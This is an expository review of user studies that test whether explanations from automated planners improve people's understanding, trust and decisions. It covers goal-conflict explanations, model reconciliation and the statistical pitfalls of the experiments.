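# User studies on whether plan explanations improve human understanding and trust

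## What plan explanations are and what studies of them measure

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner takes a formal description of a task and returns a plan, a sequence of actions meant to lead from a starting situation to a goal. Engineers have used planners for work such as drilling, emergency response and space missions. A plan explanation is information given to a person about why the planner chose a plan or an action, or why it left another out.

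People who build such explanations usually expect them to improve both understanding and trust. Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, warned that users may mistrust a system that gives no good reasons for its advice, and may disregard it, especially in critical situations. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, likewise considered explanation important for building trust in planners. Proving that an explanation is logically correct cannot settle these claims about people, so researchers run user studies in which people look at plans, with or without an explanation, and then answer questions or make decisions.

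### A robot with two parcels

A small invented task illustrates the basic ideas. A delivery robot stands at a depot with its lid open. Next to it are a box of medicine for the clinic and a box of books for the school. The robot's battery holds 10 units of charge. The river road to the clinic uses 4 units, the market road to the clinic uses 6, and the road to the school uses 5. No road joins the clinic to the school, so the robot has to go through the depot to travel between them.

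The planning model is the planner's description of all this. It contains the starting facts, the goals, and what each action requires and changes. Two of the actions look like this.

| Action | Requires | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Load a parcel | Robot and parcel are in the same place; the lid is open | The parcel is in the robot; it is no longer in that place |
| Drive along a road | The robot is at one end of the road; the lid is closed; the battery has enough charge | The robot is at the other end; it is no longer where it started; the charge drops by the cost of the road |

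The robot can also open its lid, close it, and unload a parcel while the lid is open. Planning researchers call the requirements preconditions and the changes effects. In the notation of Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a state is simply the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action can go ahead if all its preconditions are in that set, and the next state follows by a simple rule:

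new state = (old state without the deleted facts) together with the added facts

If we ignore the battery for now, the state might be {robot at depot, medicine in robot, lid closed}. Driving to the clinic deletes "robot at depot" and adds "robot at clinic". The other two facts stay true.

One plan for delivering the medicine is to load it, close the lid, take the river road, open the lid, and unload it. This plan is valid because each action's preconditions hold when the robot takes that action, and the goal holds at the end. Without "close the lid", the plan would be invalid because the robot could not start driving. A plan that goes through the market is also valid, but it is poor because it uses 6 units when 4 would be enough. A plan is optimal if no valid plan uses fewer units. Invalidity and poor quality are different faults, and people may be better at noticing one than the other.

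A policy is a rule that tells an agent which action to take in each situation. The robot's policy might tell it to close the lid whenever the parcel is inside and the lid is open. The policy therefore still applies if a bump in the road knocks the lid open, a situation the five-step plan doesn't cover. A Markov decision process is a model of a task in which actions have uncertain outcomes that carry rewards or costs, and the probabilities of those outcomes depend only on the present state and the action. A partially observable Markov decision process models the same kind of task for an agent that cannot see the state directly and has to estimate it from imperfect observations.

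### The kinds of explanation

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) gives two reasons why even a good plan can puzzle the person who reads it. The person may understand the task differently from the planner's model, or may understand it correctly but be unable to follow the reasoning because it is too long for a human to carry out.

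A model-difference explanation corrects the points where a person's understanding of the task differs from the planning model. For example, someone who thinks a robot can drive with its lid open will see "close the lid" as a wasted step, so the explanation tells them in one sentence that the lid must be closed before the robot drives. The approach goes back to *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), which uses the example of a robot that has to tuck in its arm before it moves, a requirement that is not obvious to the person working with it.

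A goal-conflict explanation names the goals that cannot all be achieved together. For example, the books stay at the depot because driving to the clinic, back, and on to the school takes 13 units of charge and the battery holds 10. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with delivery trucks that are short of fuel. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses a parent who has time in the evening for cooking dinner or for the children's match, but not both.

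A contrastive explanation answers a question such as "Why the river road rather than the market?" by comparing the plan with the alternative the person has in mind. In the method of Krarup and colleagues, the planner turns the question into an extra constraint and solves the task again, and the person compares the two plans, here 4 units against 6. Eifler and colleagues object that the second plan may also differ from the first in ways unrelated to the question. Their explanations instead state what all the plans that meet the person's demand have in common. The constrained task may also have no plan, as with some of the questions in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), and then the person needs to hear why.

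Causal explanations give the purpose of a step within the plan. The robot closes the lid so that it can drive, it drives so that it can unload at the clinic, and it unloads there because that achieves the goal. Seegebarth and colleagues derive such chains as logical proofs. Bercher, Biundo and colleagues (*Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain*, 2014) built them into an assistant for wiring up a home theatre, and its users can ask at any point why a step is necessary.

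An explanation of a policy can give the reason for a single choice or summarize many choices. A reason might be that turning back now gives the robot its best chance of reaching a charger. A summary might be that the robot heads for the charger whenever it has less than 3 units of charge left. Some methods surveyed by Chakraborti and colleagues justify an action by how often it leads to high-value states. Others extract subgoals from the policy or state the conditions under which the agent takes a given action.

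### What a study can ask about one explanation

Suppose participants see the plan for the medicine and read this explanation: "The robot closes its lid first because it cannot drive with the lid open." A researcher could use several measures to find out whether the explanation helped.

| Outcome | Example of a question or task | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about the task | "The lid is jammed open. Can the robot reach the clinic?" | Right or wrong |
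| Predicting the next action | "The robot has just loaded the books. What will it do next?" | Match with what the robot does |
| Spotting a faulty plan | "Will this work: load the books, drive to the school, unload?" | Fault found or missed |
| Following good advice | The planner recommends a plan that works | Accepted or rejected |
| Refusing bad advice | The planner recommends a plan that fails | Accepted or rejected |
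| Trust | "I trust the autonomous system" | Rating from 1 to 7 |
| Satisfaction | "The explanation was complete" | Rating from 1 to 7 |

The first three rows measure task understanding, which is knowledge of the task or planner as shown by what a person can answer, predict or do. The two rows on advice measure reliance, which means following the system's plan or advice. Accepting a bad plan is over-reliance. The last two rows are questionnaire items. The wording of the trust item comes from *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of agents programmed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

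A planner can recommend a plan that fails, because it checks the plan against its model, and the model can be wrong or out of date. If the river road flooded this morning and nobody has updated the model, the planner will keep recommending that road. It can even give a causal explanation that is correct according to the model.

Suppose a participant named Ines reads the sentence about the lid. She correctly answers that a jammed lid would keep the robot at the depot, and correctly predicts that the robot will close its lid after loading the books. When the researcher asks what the robot will do after delivering the medicine, Ines expects it to go back for the books. It stops instead, because it has 6 units of battery left and the trip would take 9. Nothing she read mentioned the battery. In the next round, the planner recommends the river road even though a notice on the screen mentions the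 flood, and Ines accepts. At the end, she rates her trust in the system 6 out of 7 and the explanation 7 out of 7.

The explanation did very well on Ines's ratings and the lid question, but in the flooded road case she accepted a plan that could not succeed. The neat explanation may have made her less inclined to check, though one participant can't show this. The opposite can also happen. Tom, another invented participant, finds the explanation fussy and gives the robot 3 for trust, yet he accepts the plans that work and rejects the one with the flooded road. A study that collected only ratings would conclude that the explanation succeeded with Ines and failed with Tom.

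Studies need to measure trust and reliance separately, because people can trust a planner and still check its plan when the stakes are high, or follow a planner they distrust when they have no time to think. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Sreedharan and colleagues describe it as a willingness to put oneself in a vulnerable position. They are also wary of satisfaction as a measure, since a misleading explanation can satisfy people if it matches what they want to hear.

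More trust is not always better, because people can also trust a system when it is wrong. If five of ten recommended plans are bad and a user accepts all ten, counting acceptances alone would give her a perfect score even though she accepted five bad plans. Trust calibration is the degree to which trust or reliance is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. A study can measure it only if the system is sometimes wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), for example, each participant saw eight science and mathematics problems, and four of the answers were incorrect by design. That study tested explanations from large language models (programs that generate text), not from planners.

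Researchers do not always separate these outcomes. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies with non-experts typically measure task performance, trust calibration, or self-reported understanding and trust. Self-reported understanding is a person's opinion of their own knowledge, and that opinion can be wrong. Ines, for example, would probably have rated her understanding highly just before she got the battery question wrong.

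### How the experiments work

To find out whether an explanation changes anything, a researcher has to compare people who received it with people who did not, and the groups must be alike in other respects. If participants could choose whether to open the explanation, the careful ones might open it more often, and they might have done better anyway. Random assignment, in which a computer decides by chance who goes into which group, spreads care, experience and mood roughly evenly across the groups, and more evenly when the groups are larger.

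In a between-subjects design, each participant works under only one condition. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* used this design with five conditions. A within-subjects design puts each participant through every condition, for example five plans with explanations and five without. This needs fewer participants because each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in ability cancel out. However, it allows carry-over between conditions. Once Ines has learned the rule about the lid, she will still know it when the explanations disappear. Researchers can start half the participants on each condition to even out the effects of practice and tiredness, but this doesn't make anybody forget a rule. Carry-over is therefore a serious drawback when explanations are meant to teach, but it matters much less when the question is about preference. In *Contrastive explanations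 of BDI agents*, participants said whether they preferred a full or a contrastive explanation of the same decision, so they had to see both.

To test whether explanations help, the most useful comparison is with a group that does the same task with the same system but receives no explanation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions outside planning, included such a group alongside three kinds of explanation and measured understanding separately from demonstrated trust. Other studies compare one explanation with another. Fouilhé and colleagues randomly assigned people to either a conversational interface built on language models or one that fills in fixed templates. This design can show which interface serves people better, but not whether they would have done just as well without either.

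Two random groups will rarely score exactly the same, so a difference between them may be due to chance. Suppose 20 people see the explanation and 20 do not, and 14 people in the first group (70 per cent) spot a faulty plan, compared with 9 in the second (45 per cent). The researcher starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the explanation makes no difference, and computes a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis were true. For these invented numbers, the usual test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.11. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this result would not be significant. A p-value of 0.11 does not mean there is an 11 per cent chance that the explanation is useless, and a result that misses the threshold does not prove that it is.

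The 95 per cent confidence interval is often more informative. It gives a range for the size of the effect, and if the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. In the example, the interval runs from roughly 5 percentage points worse to 55 points better, so the data are consistent with anything from slight harm to a very large benefit. With ten times as many people and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 16 and 34 points better, and the p-value would drop far below 0.001. A huge study can also produce a tiny p-value for an improvement too small to notice in practice.

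Measuring many outcomes raises the risk of a false positive. If an explanation had no effect and a researcher tested all seven outcomes in the table above at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one statistically significant result would be about 30 per cent, assuming the tests were independent. Readers should therefore check which outcome the researchers named as the main one before they collected the data.

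## Whether explanations help people see which goals conflict

People often have more goals than any one plan can achieve. To make a good choice about which to give up, they need to know which goals conflict. Goal-conflict explanations provide this information, and three user studies have tested whether it helps people make better choices. The planning researcher Rebecca Eifler worked on all three, so the evidence comes from one line of research rather than from independent teams.

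### How a list of conflicts answers "why not?"

A minimal unsolvable goal subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but if any one goal is dropped, some plan can achieve the rest. Fouilhé and colleagues call such a set a conflict.

In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook and go to a match, but has time in the evening for only one of the last two. Shopping is worth 1 point, cooking 2 and the match 3. The minimal conflict is {cooking, match}. The set {shopping, cooking, match} is also impossible, but it isn't minimal, because cooking and the match still conflict without shopping. The paper's text gives the conflict as two separate sets, {cooking} and {match}, which is a misprint because it would mean that the parent could neither cook nor go to the match. Those two sets are the corrections, and each contains a goal the parent can drop to make the rest possible.

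A correction has to remove at least one goal from every conflict. If shopping also conflicted with the match, the parent could drop the match alone, or drop both cooking and shopping. The parent would lose 3 points either way.

To find the conflicts, Eifler and colleagues have a planner check whether any plan achieves all the goals. If none does, they remove one goal at a time and check again. In the example, {shopping, cooking} and {shopping, match} can both be achieved, so they need no further checks. The set {cooking, match} can't, but each of its two goals can be achieved alone, so the pair is a conflict. In the worst case, the number of checks roughly doubles with each added goal, so the researchers computed all the conflicts before their participants arrived.

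Once the list exists, answering a question is quick. Suppose the current plan includes shopping and the match, and the parent asks why it leaves out cooking. The program takes every conflict that contains cooking, strikes cooking from it, and keeps the remainder if the current plan achieves all of it. For any missing goal p:

answers to "why not p?" = C without p, for each conflict C that contains p and whose other goals the plan achieves

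Here the remainder is {match}, so the answer is "Because then you would have to give up the match." If the plan included only shopping, no conflict would qualify, and the program would reply that the parent can add cooking.

Conflicts among three or more goals take more care to interpret. In an example from Eifler and colleagues, a truck has enough fuel to deliver any two of three packages but not all three. A user who wants the first package delivered must therefore give up one of the other two, but can choose which.

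The answer leaves that choice to the user. In the studies, neither the planner nor the explanation program had access to the points, so participants had to notice for themselves, for instance, that shopping plus the match is worth 4 and shopping plus cooking only 3. The answer also doesn't explain why two goals conflict. *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, by Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann, aims to explain this.

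### A pilot with six researchers

Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a web tool for planning in rounds. In each round, the user selects the goals that the plan must achieve, receives a plan, and may ask why it misses some other goal. Six planning researchers from Eifler and Hoffmann's university tried the tool on a task with two trucks with 3 units of fuel each, five packages, and 11 goals. The goals included conditions such as carrying two particular packages in the same truck. Each goal was worth 1 to 3 points, and a plan's utility was the sum of the points for the goals it achieved. The best possible plan had a utility of 14.

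Eifler and Hoffmann designed the method for people who find it hard to put their preferences into numbers, and they admit that using fixed points contradicts that purpose. Without points, though, participants would have had no reason to prefer one plan to another.

Three of the six participants could ask questions, and all three reached a utility of 9, after 6.3 rounds on average. Among the three who could not ask, one gave up after five rounds, and the other two used all ten allowed rounds and averaged 8.5. Utility is counted in whole points, so at least one of those two must have matched or beaten everyone in the explanation group. Including the person who gave up, the average without explanations was 7.3. Eifler and Hoffmann considered the sample too small for a proper statistical analysis and claimed only a tendency. The explanation group rated the helpfulness of the explanations at 3.66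 out of 5, a moderately positive score from people who already knew the method.

The complaints were more useful than the scores. Almost everybody began by selecting goals that could not all be achieved together, and the tool could not yet explain why. The next version could explain this by listing the conflicts among the selected goals.

### Three tasks with a hundred runs each

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues reported the main test in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022). They moved the experiment to Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and wrote three tasks. In Transport, trucks with limited fuel deliver packages. In Parent's Afternoon, a parent drives relatives and a friend to lessons before they start and to shops before they close. In Rovers, a vehicle on Mars with limited energy and storage collects data and has to send it to a relay while the relay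 is in range.

| Task | Goals | Conflicts | Advantage in utility with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 15 | 37 | Significant from 15 minutes onwards |
| Parent's Afternoon | 13 | 25 | Significant throughout |
| Rovers | 14 | 102 | Not significant |

A conflict between two goals is easy to find and remember, so the researchers built the tasks mostly around conflicts among three or more. They also adjusted the difficulty in small trial runs, because crowd workers tend to give up on hard tasks and explanations can't improve results on easy ones. The results therefore apply to a fairly narrow range of difficulty.

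Each task had 50 runs with access to explanations and 50 without. A computer assigned newcomers to a group at random, and people who came back for another task stayed in the same group. In total, 87 people took part without explanations and 108 with them. The groups were not entirely comparable, because the researchers dropped people who had access to explanations but asked no questions, and applied no similar filter to the other group. Everyone earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 that rose with the utility of their best plan.

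Participants had up to 30 minutes for the task itself, and the researchers tracked the best utility each person had reached. In Parent's Afternoon, the explanation group had higher utility from the start, with p-values of about 0.01 after 9, 18 and 30 minutes. In Transport, the two groups performed similarly at first (the p-value for the difference in means was 0.46 after 9 minutes). Then improvement slowed in the group without explanations while the other group kept improving, and by 18 minutes the p-value was 0.01.

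In Rovers the explanation group made quicker progress early on, but the others caught up. The p-value for the means was 0.16 after 9 minutes and 0.88 after 30. (The paper describes these values as the likelihood of the null hypothesis, which is a common mistake.)

Significance at every point of the timeline is closer to one finding than to many, because the researchers plotted the best plan each participant had found so far. A participant's line could never go down, so a lead that a group gained in minute 9 tended to carry over to minute 18.

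Eifler and colleagues suggest that Rovers turned out differently because of its complexity, since it combines limited resources with time windows and has far more conflicts. A long list of conflicts may be hard to use even when every entry is correct. But the tasks also differed in how familiar they were, and everyone who did several did them in the same order. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier and smaller version of the study by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, had 20 people per group on the same three tasks. In that version, 30 of the 40 participants in Parent's Afternoon had already used the tool, compared with 17 of 40 in Rovers. The clearest success may therefore be partly due to practice as well as to the subject.

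To examine the effect of practice, the researchers split the Rovers participants of the larger study into newcomers and people who had returned from an earlier task. Within the explanation group, returning users did better than newcomers, with p-values for the medians of 0.04 after 18 minutes and 0.02 after 30. But this result concerns experience rather than explanations, and the comparison is skewed because people who accept an invitation to a second long puzzle probably liked the first. Among returning users, the gap between those with and without explanations was wider than among all participants, but the p-values for the means were 0.17, 0.50 and 0.40 after 9, 18 and 30 minutes. Explanations may start to help in Rovers once people know the tool, but these results don't establish that.

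Participants who had the explanations rated their helpfulness at about 6 out of 7 in all three tasks, including Rovers, where the rating was higher than their performance would suggest. They also tended to be more satisfied with their own results than participants without explanations, although only one of the four reported comparisons had a p-value below 0.05.

### Asking in one's own words

In 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues assumed that goal-conflict explanations were better than no explanations and studied how people ask for them. They randomly assigned 131 participants to one of two interfaces. With the template interface, 65 people chose questions from a fixed list and received a plain list of goals in reply. The other 66 could type their own questions or click on suggested ones. A small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated each question into formal terms and put the answer into ordinary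 English, but a planning program still computed the conflicts.

The task was a new Parent's Afternoon with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and a time limit of 15 minutes. Participants saw which goals each plan achieved and which it missed, but not the plan itself. To reach the maximum utility of 27, they had to drop six goals, including a drink with friends, which was one of the most valuable at 3 points. Someone who picks the most valuable goals first and then fills in the rest is therefore likely to miss the maximum. In the 2022 study, 19 per cent of the answers about strategy described this approach.

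The two groups scored almost the same. Mean utility was 20.8 with the conversational interface and 20.5 with the templates, and 10 people in the first group and 9 in the second found the best combination. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the means and their spread, runs from 1.2 points worse to 1.8 points better with the conversational interface. Any real difference in average utility is therefore likely to be small on a scale that ends at 27. Fouilhé and colleagues also saw a trend towards higher utility with the conversational interface after the same number of rounds, but it was not significant either, and it disappeared when they plotted utility against time. They guess that the conversations took up the time people saved by needing fewer rounds.

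Fouilhé and colleagues left out a no-explanation group because the 2022 study had already made that comparison. But the 2022 study found its clearest benefit with 25 conflicts and no significant benefit with 102. Fouilhé and colleagues' task had 224, so the comparison would have been worth repeating.

Participants did rate the conversational interface higher on average on every questionnaire item, and the difference was significant for the two items about how much the explanations helped people improve their plans and made the task easier. The accuracy of the conversations is less clear. The language model correctly identified both the question's type and its subject for 91 of 100 randomly sampled questions, but the researchers did not measure whether its summaries of the conflicts were correct.

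Fouilhé and colleagues found that people in the conversational group who asked more questions reached higher utility (r = 0.33, p = 0.007), while the template group showed no significant relation (r = −0.16). They take this as a sign that conversational explanations benefit people who engage with them. It is equally possible that persistent people ask more questions, also try more combinations, and would have done well with any interface. Nobody assigned participants to ask many questions or few, so the correlation cannot show which account is right. It is also modest, accounting for about 11 per cent of the variation in utility. The smaller version of the Eifler study had already found correlations of 0.30 to 0.33 in all three of its tasks without any language model, although they were not significant with only 20 people in each. If those figures are roughly right, the conversation does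 not produce the link.

### Learning the conflicts or looking them up

Eifler and colleagues conclude from the higher utility in 2022 that explanations helped people understand the task better. They argue that participants needed to understand how the goals depend on one another to perform well. This is plausible for the group without explanations, which had to discover the conflicts by trial and error and remember them, whereas the explanation group could look them up.

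A participant can do very well by looking things up. Suppose she starts from any combination of goals that works and asks, for each missing goal, what she would have to give up to add it. If the answer is "nothing", she adds the goal. If she would lose goals worth fewer points, she swaps, and otherwise she moves on. In the example of the parent's evening, she might start with shopping and cooking and ask about the match. Adding it would mean giving up cooking, but the match is worth 3 points and cooking 2, so she swaps and reaches the best plan. She can forget each answer as soon as she has acted on it, so she can find the best plan without learning which goals conflict.

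Some participants seem to have worked in roughly this way. In the 2026 study, the conversational group asked whether a goal could be added far more often than they asked any other type of question. They often did this by clicking a suggested question about whether any other goals would fit alongside the current ones. The question is sensible, and it conveniently leaves the search to the program.

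Speed may also account for part of the advantage. Participants without explanations could test a combination too, by requesting a plan for it and seeing whether the tool returned one. But the tool computed each plan on the spot, and the researchers had aimed only to keep the wait within 30 seconds, whereas the answers to questions came from an existing list. Under a time limit, quicker checks leave time for more of them, which can raise utility even if nobody learns anything.

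Other evidence from the smaller study does point towards learning. Seven people in the explanation group wrote that they had used the questions to understand the conflicts better, and one participant mentioned working out which goals conflicted most frequently. That is knowledge about the task as a whole, which someone using the explanations as a calculator wouldn't need. Eifler and colleagues also asked everybody how confident they were that they knew which goals could go together. This is the closest any of the three studies came to comparing understanding between people with and without explanations, but it measured confidence rather than knowledge, and the explanation group had only a small advantage. Three participants weren't sure what a conflict meant, and asked whether achieving one goal in it ruled out just one of the others or all of them. The researchers comment that it rules out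 all of them, which contradicts their definition. Any smaller set of the goals in a conflict is achievable, so giving up one goal is enough to resolve it. A crowd worker with half an hour could easily make the same mistake as the researchers.

In Rovers, people with explanations may have learned more than the others but scored no higher because the task was too long for the knowledge to help. Or the participants who had to find conflicts without explanations may have remembered them better. Utility alone can't rule out either possibility.

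A better test would have both groups plan as before, then remove everyone's access to the question facility and the planner. The researcher would show participants combinations of goals, including some they had never tried, and ask whether one plan could achieve each combination. Half of the combinations should be possible, so that answering "no" every time would be right only half the time. The explanation group would answer more questions correctly than the other group if it had learned the conflicts, but would do no better, and perhaps worse, if it had merely consulted the interface.

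The researcher could then change the points and let people plan again without explanations. Suppose cooking is now worth 5 points instead of 2. Cooking and the match still conflict, but the best choice changes from shopping and the match (4 points) to shopping and cooking (6 points). A participant who remembers the conflict can see this at once, while one who remembers only the old winning combination will choose wrongly.

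It would also help to add a third group whose interface replies only "possible" or "not possible", without naming the conflicting goals. Fouilhé and colleagues' templates already include such a reply. If this group planned as well as the group with full explanations, the benefit would come from quickly checking what is feasible, and naming the conflict would add little.

The result in Parent's Afternoon is still just as useful to someone who will always have the tool. Eifler, Fišer and colleagues later described the explanations as useful, without qualification, in *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations*. The utility scores support this for two of the three tasks. Understanding matters more when the tool is absent or circumstances change. If the organizers move the match to the afternoon, it no longer conflicts with cooking, but a parent can't tell that if she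 knows only that the two conflicted and not that both took up the evening.

Some participants in the 2022 study lacked more basic knowledge about the rules of the task. When Eifler and colleagues asked the group without explanations what they would have liked explained, 16 per cent of the answers concerned conflicts between goals and 14 per cent concerned the rules, such as whether a truck may go back the way it came or leave a package somewhere for another truck to collect.

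## Whether explanations correct a person's picture of the planner's rules

Someone who doesn't know whether a truck may go back the way it came needs to learn that rule, and a list of conflicts won't provide it. Model-difference explanations supply missing rules and facts. Planning researchers call the method for choosing these explanations model reconciliation.

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define it with two models of the same task. The first is the planning model. The second describes, in the same form, what the person believes. An explanation is a set of changes to the second model that makes the planner's plan optimal there too:

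cost of the plan in the changed model = cost of the cheapest plan in the changed model

Once this holds, the person should be unable to think of a better plan, but only if the program has the person's beliefs right, the person accepts the changes, and the person can find the best plan as reliably as a planner can. The basic method assumes all three, so only studies with people can show whether it works.

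### Choosing which mistakes to correct

Suppose a new dispatcher at the depot, Dina, has three wrong ideas about how much charge the roads use.

| Road | Dina's belief | Planning model | Does the plan use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| River road to the clinic | 5 units | 4 units | Yes |
| Market road to the clinic | 3 units | 6 units | No |
| Road to the school | 7 units | 5 units | No |

The robot takes the medicine along the river road. Dina objects, because she thinks the market road would use 3 units instead of 5.

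The full list of differences corrects all three of Dina's figures and convinces her, but it includes the road to the school, which has nothing to do with the medicine. A list restricted to the actions in the plan corrects only the river road, from 5 units to 4. Dina still believes the market road uses 3, so she still objects. The smallest sufficient list corrects only the market road, from 3 units to 6. She still believes the river road uses 5, but that is less than 6, so she accepts the plan.

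To find the smallest list of corrections, a program starts from the person's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until the plan becomes optimal. How much shorter this list is than the full list of differences varies a lot. When Sreedharan and colleagues introduced ten differences in block-stacking problems, two or three corrections were enough. In parcel-transport problems with five differences, the smallest list had four or five.

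A minimal explanation can also stop working when the user learns more. The robot in the 2017 paper must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. For a user who knows none of this, the shortest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again because it seems to lack a step that lowers the torso. A slightly longer explanation avoids the problem by stating that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

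Shorter explanations therefore teach people less about the planner's rules. Dina accepts the plan after one correction, but she would get a question about the river road wrong.

### What people write when they do the explaining

In 2019, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and two co-authors published what they believed to be the first user studies of these explanations in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, which has the same main title as the 2017 paper. Participants wrote explanations in the first study, then in the second study participants read explanations and judged plans.

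In the study's scenario, a robot inside a building damaged in a disaster knows where rubble blocks the way, while a commander outside has an outdated map. Students played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map with the plan on it next to the commander's map, and marked corrections on the commander's map to convince the commander that the plan was correct and optimal. The researchers excluded five people who had misunderstood the instructions. Of the remaining 22 participants, 12 could write as much as they liked and 10 had been asked to use as little information as possible.

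Most explanations from the first group listed every difference, while most from the second were minimal. Few in either group listed only the differences related to the plan, a kind of explanation that may leave another plan looking better. The researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being told to. They suggest that participants didn't because the full lists were short and nobody was in a hurry.

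The switch to minimal lists shows that people can usually tell which differences matter to a plan. It is weaker evidence that people explain plans by correcting each other's models unprompted, because the researchers had told participants to mark changes on the map, as they acknowledge. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* cites the two studies as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural way to explain plans, but the researchers had requested some of the behaviour it relies on.

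Most participants agreed that map corrections were necessary, but they were less sure that corrections were sufficient, and many chose to write extra notes. Some compared the cost of the plan with the cost of another route. Some addressed only the few alternatives that the commander was likely to have in mind. Others left out corrections that the commander could work out by watching the robot. For example, a commander who had just seen the robot drive down a corridor would already know that the corridor was clear.

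People may also prefer one of two equally short explanations. Suppose Dina also doesn't know that the market road requires a permit, which the robot lacks. Either the permit or the 6 units of charge is now enough to justify the river road. The permit is something the action requires, while the charge is something it changes. *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* (Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) compared kinds of difference that the theory treats as interchangeable, using a task about transporting cargo. People preferred explanations about the effects of actions, so Dina would probably rather hear about the charge. Her preference wouldn't show whether she would remember it better.

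### Teaching a wrong rule and then correcting it

Model reconciliation requires knowing what the person believes, which an experimenter usually doesn't know. In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) solved this by teaching participants something false, so that they could correct a known mistake and see whether the correction worked.

The task was to move a package between two cities using trucks and planes. Each city had two locations, one of them a hub. In the true model, planes fly only between hubs. Half of the participants learned the task without that rule, and the other half learned the rule but got a wrong starting location for the package. Within each half, 50 randomly chosen people later received the correction as text, and the other 50 received it through VizXP, a display with an animated map and a diagram of what each action requires. The diagram marked wrong and missing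 facts in colour. VizXP also showed the explanation in words, so the study compared text alone with text and pictures.

The study recruited 200 participants through Prolific. They first tried to write a plan that worked under the false description, using a button to test it. Thirty failed and one missed the attention checks, which left 169. The researchers then told the remaining participants that the description had contained errors and showed them the explanation. Participants answered seven questions about the explanation, then tried to repair their plans without the test button. They earned a bonus for each planning task they succeeded at.

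| Measure | Text with pictures (86 people) | Text alone (83 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | 0.02 |
| People who repaired their plan | 69.8% | 62.7% | 0.41 |
| Average time for a successful repair | 203 seconds | 251 seconds | 0.48 |

Only the difference in comprehension was significant. (The paper reports 193 people in that test, which is inconsistent with the 169 it reports analysing.) For repaired plans, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 percentage points worse with pictures to 21 points better, so the result is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or none.

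The picture group's advantage may not come entirely from the explanation. Its members had already used VizXP to write their first plan, while the others had worked with a list of steps. Kumar and colleagues did this so that nobody would receive the explanation in an unfamiliar display, but the pictures may have helped that group understand the task better before it saw any explanation.

The results also look different when participants are split by background. The paper gives separate figures for people who had studied computer science, and subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for everyone else.

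| Background | Measure | Text with pictures | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (29 and 41 people) | Questions right, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.34 |
| Computer science (29 and 41 people) | Repaired plans | 79% | 59% |
| Other (57 and 42 people) | Questions right, out of 7 | 5.40 | 5.17 |
| Other (57 and 42 people) | Repaired plans | 65% | 67% |

Nearly all of the benefit is in the computer science group. Kumar and colleagues conclude that VizXP is useful for experienced users, and suspect that some of the others never understood the planning task and got through the first stage by pressing the test button. That suspicion doesn't fit the scores well, because with text alone, people without a computer science background answered more questions correctly than people with one. The safest reading is probably that the subgroups differ by chance, as groups this small often do. Still, the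 study offers little evidence that pictures help newcomers, the people one would most want to help.

People also answered more questions correctly when the mistake concerned the package's starting place than when it concerned the rule about hubs (5.72 against 5.09 with pictures, 5.02 against 4.48 with text). Kumar and colleagues see little difference here, but the gaps are almost as large as the one between pictures and text. The questions may have been harder in one version, so this doesn't prove that rules are harder to correct than facts. The distinction still matters for reading the literature, because the rubble in the disaster study was also a matter of fact. Only 83 people across these two studies received a correction to a rule about what an action requires.

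### Knowing the rule and using it

Eleven people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but then failed to repair their plan. Kumar and colleagues infer that these people understood the explanation and made typing errors. They suggest that the comprehension score is the more accurate measure of understanding.

Typing errors are plausible, since without the test button a slip would go unnoticed. But the mistakes could also arise because answering a question about a rule and using that rule to repair a plan are different abilities. Someone who has just read that planes fly only between hubs can easily say whether a plane may leave from somewhere else. To repair the plan, she has to notice that the package isn't at a hub, load it onto a truck, drive it to one, unload it, load it onto a plane, and perhaps do much the same at the other end. She can know the rule and still lose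 track halfway, just as a student can recite a formula and then get the exercise wrong.

The failed plans could help settle the matter, because flying a plane from an ordinary location repeats the old mistake, while naming the wrong truck in a single step looks more like a slip.

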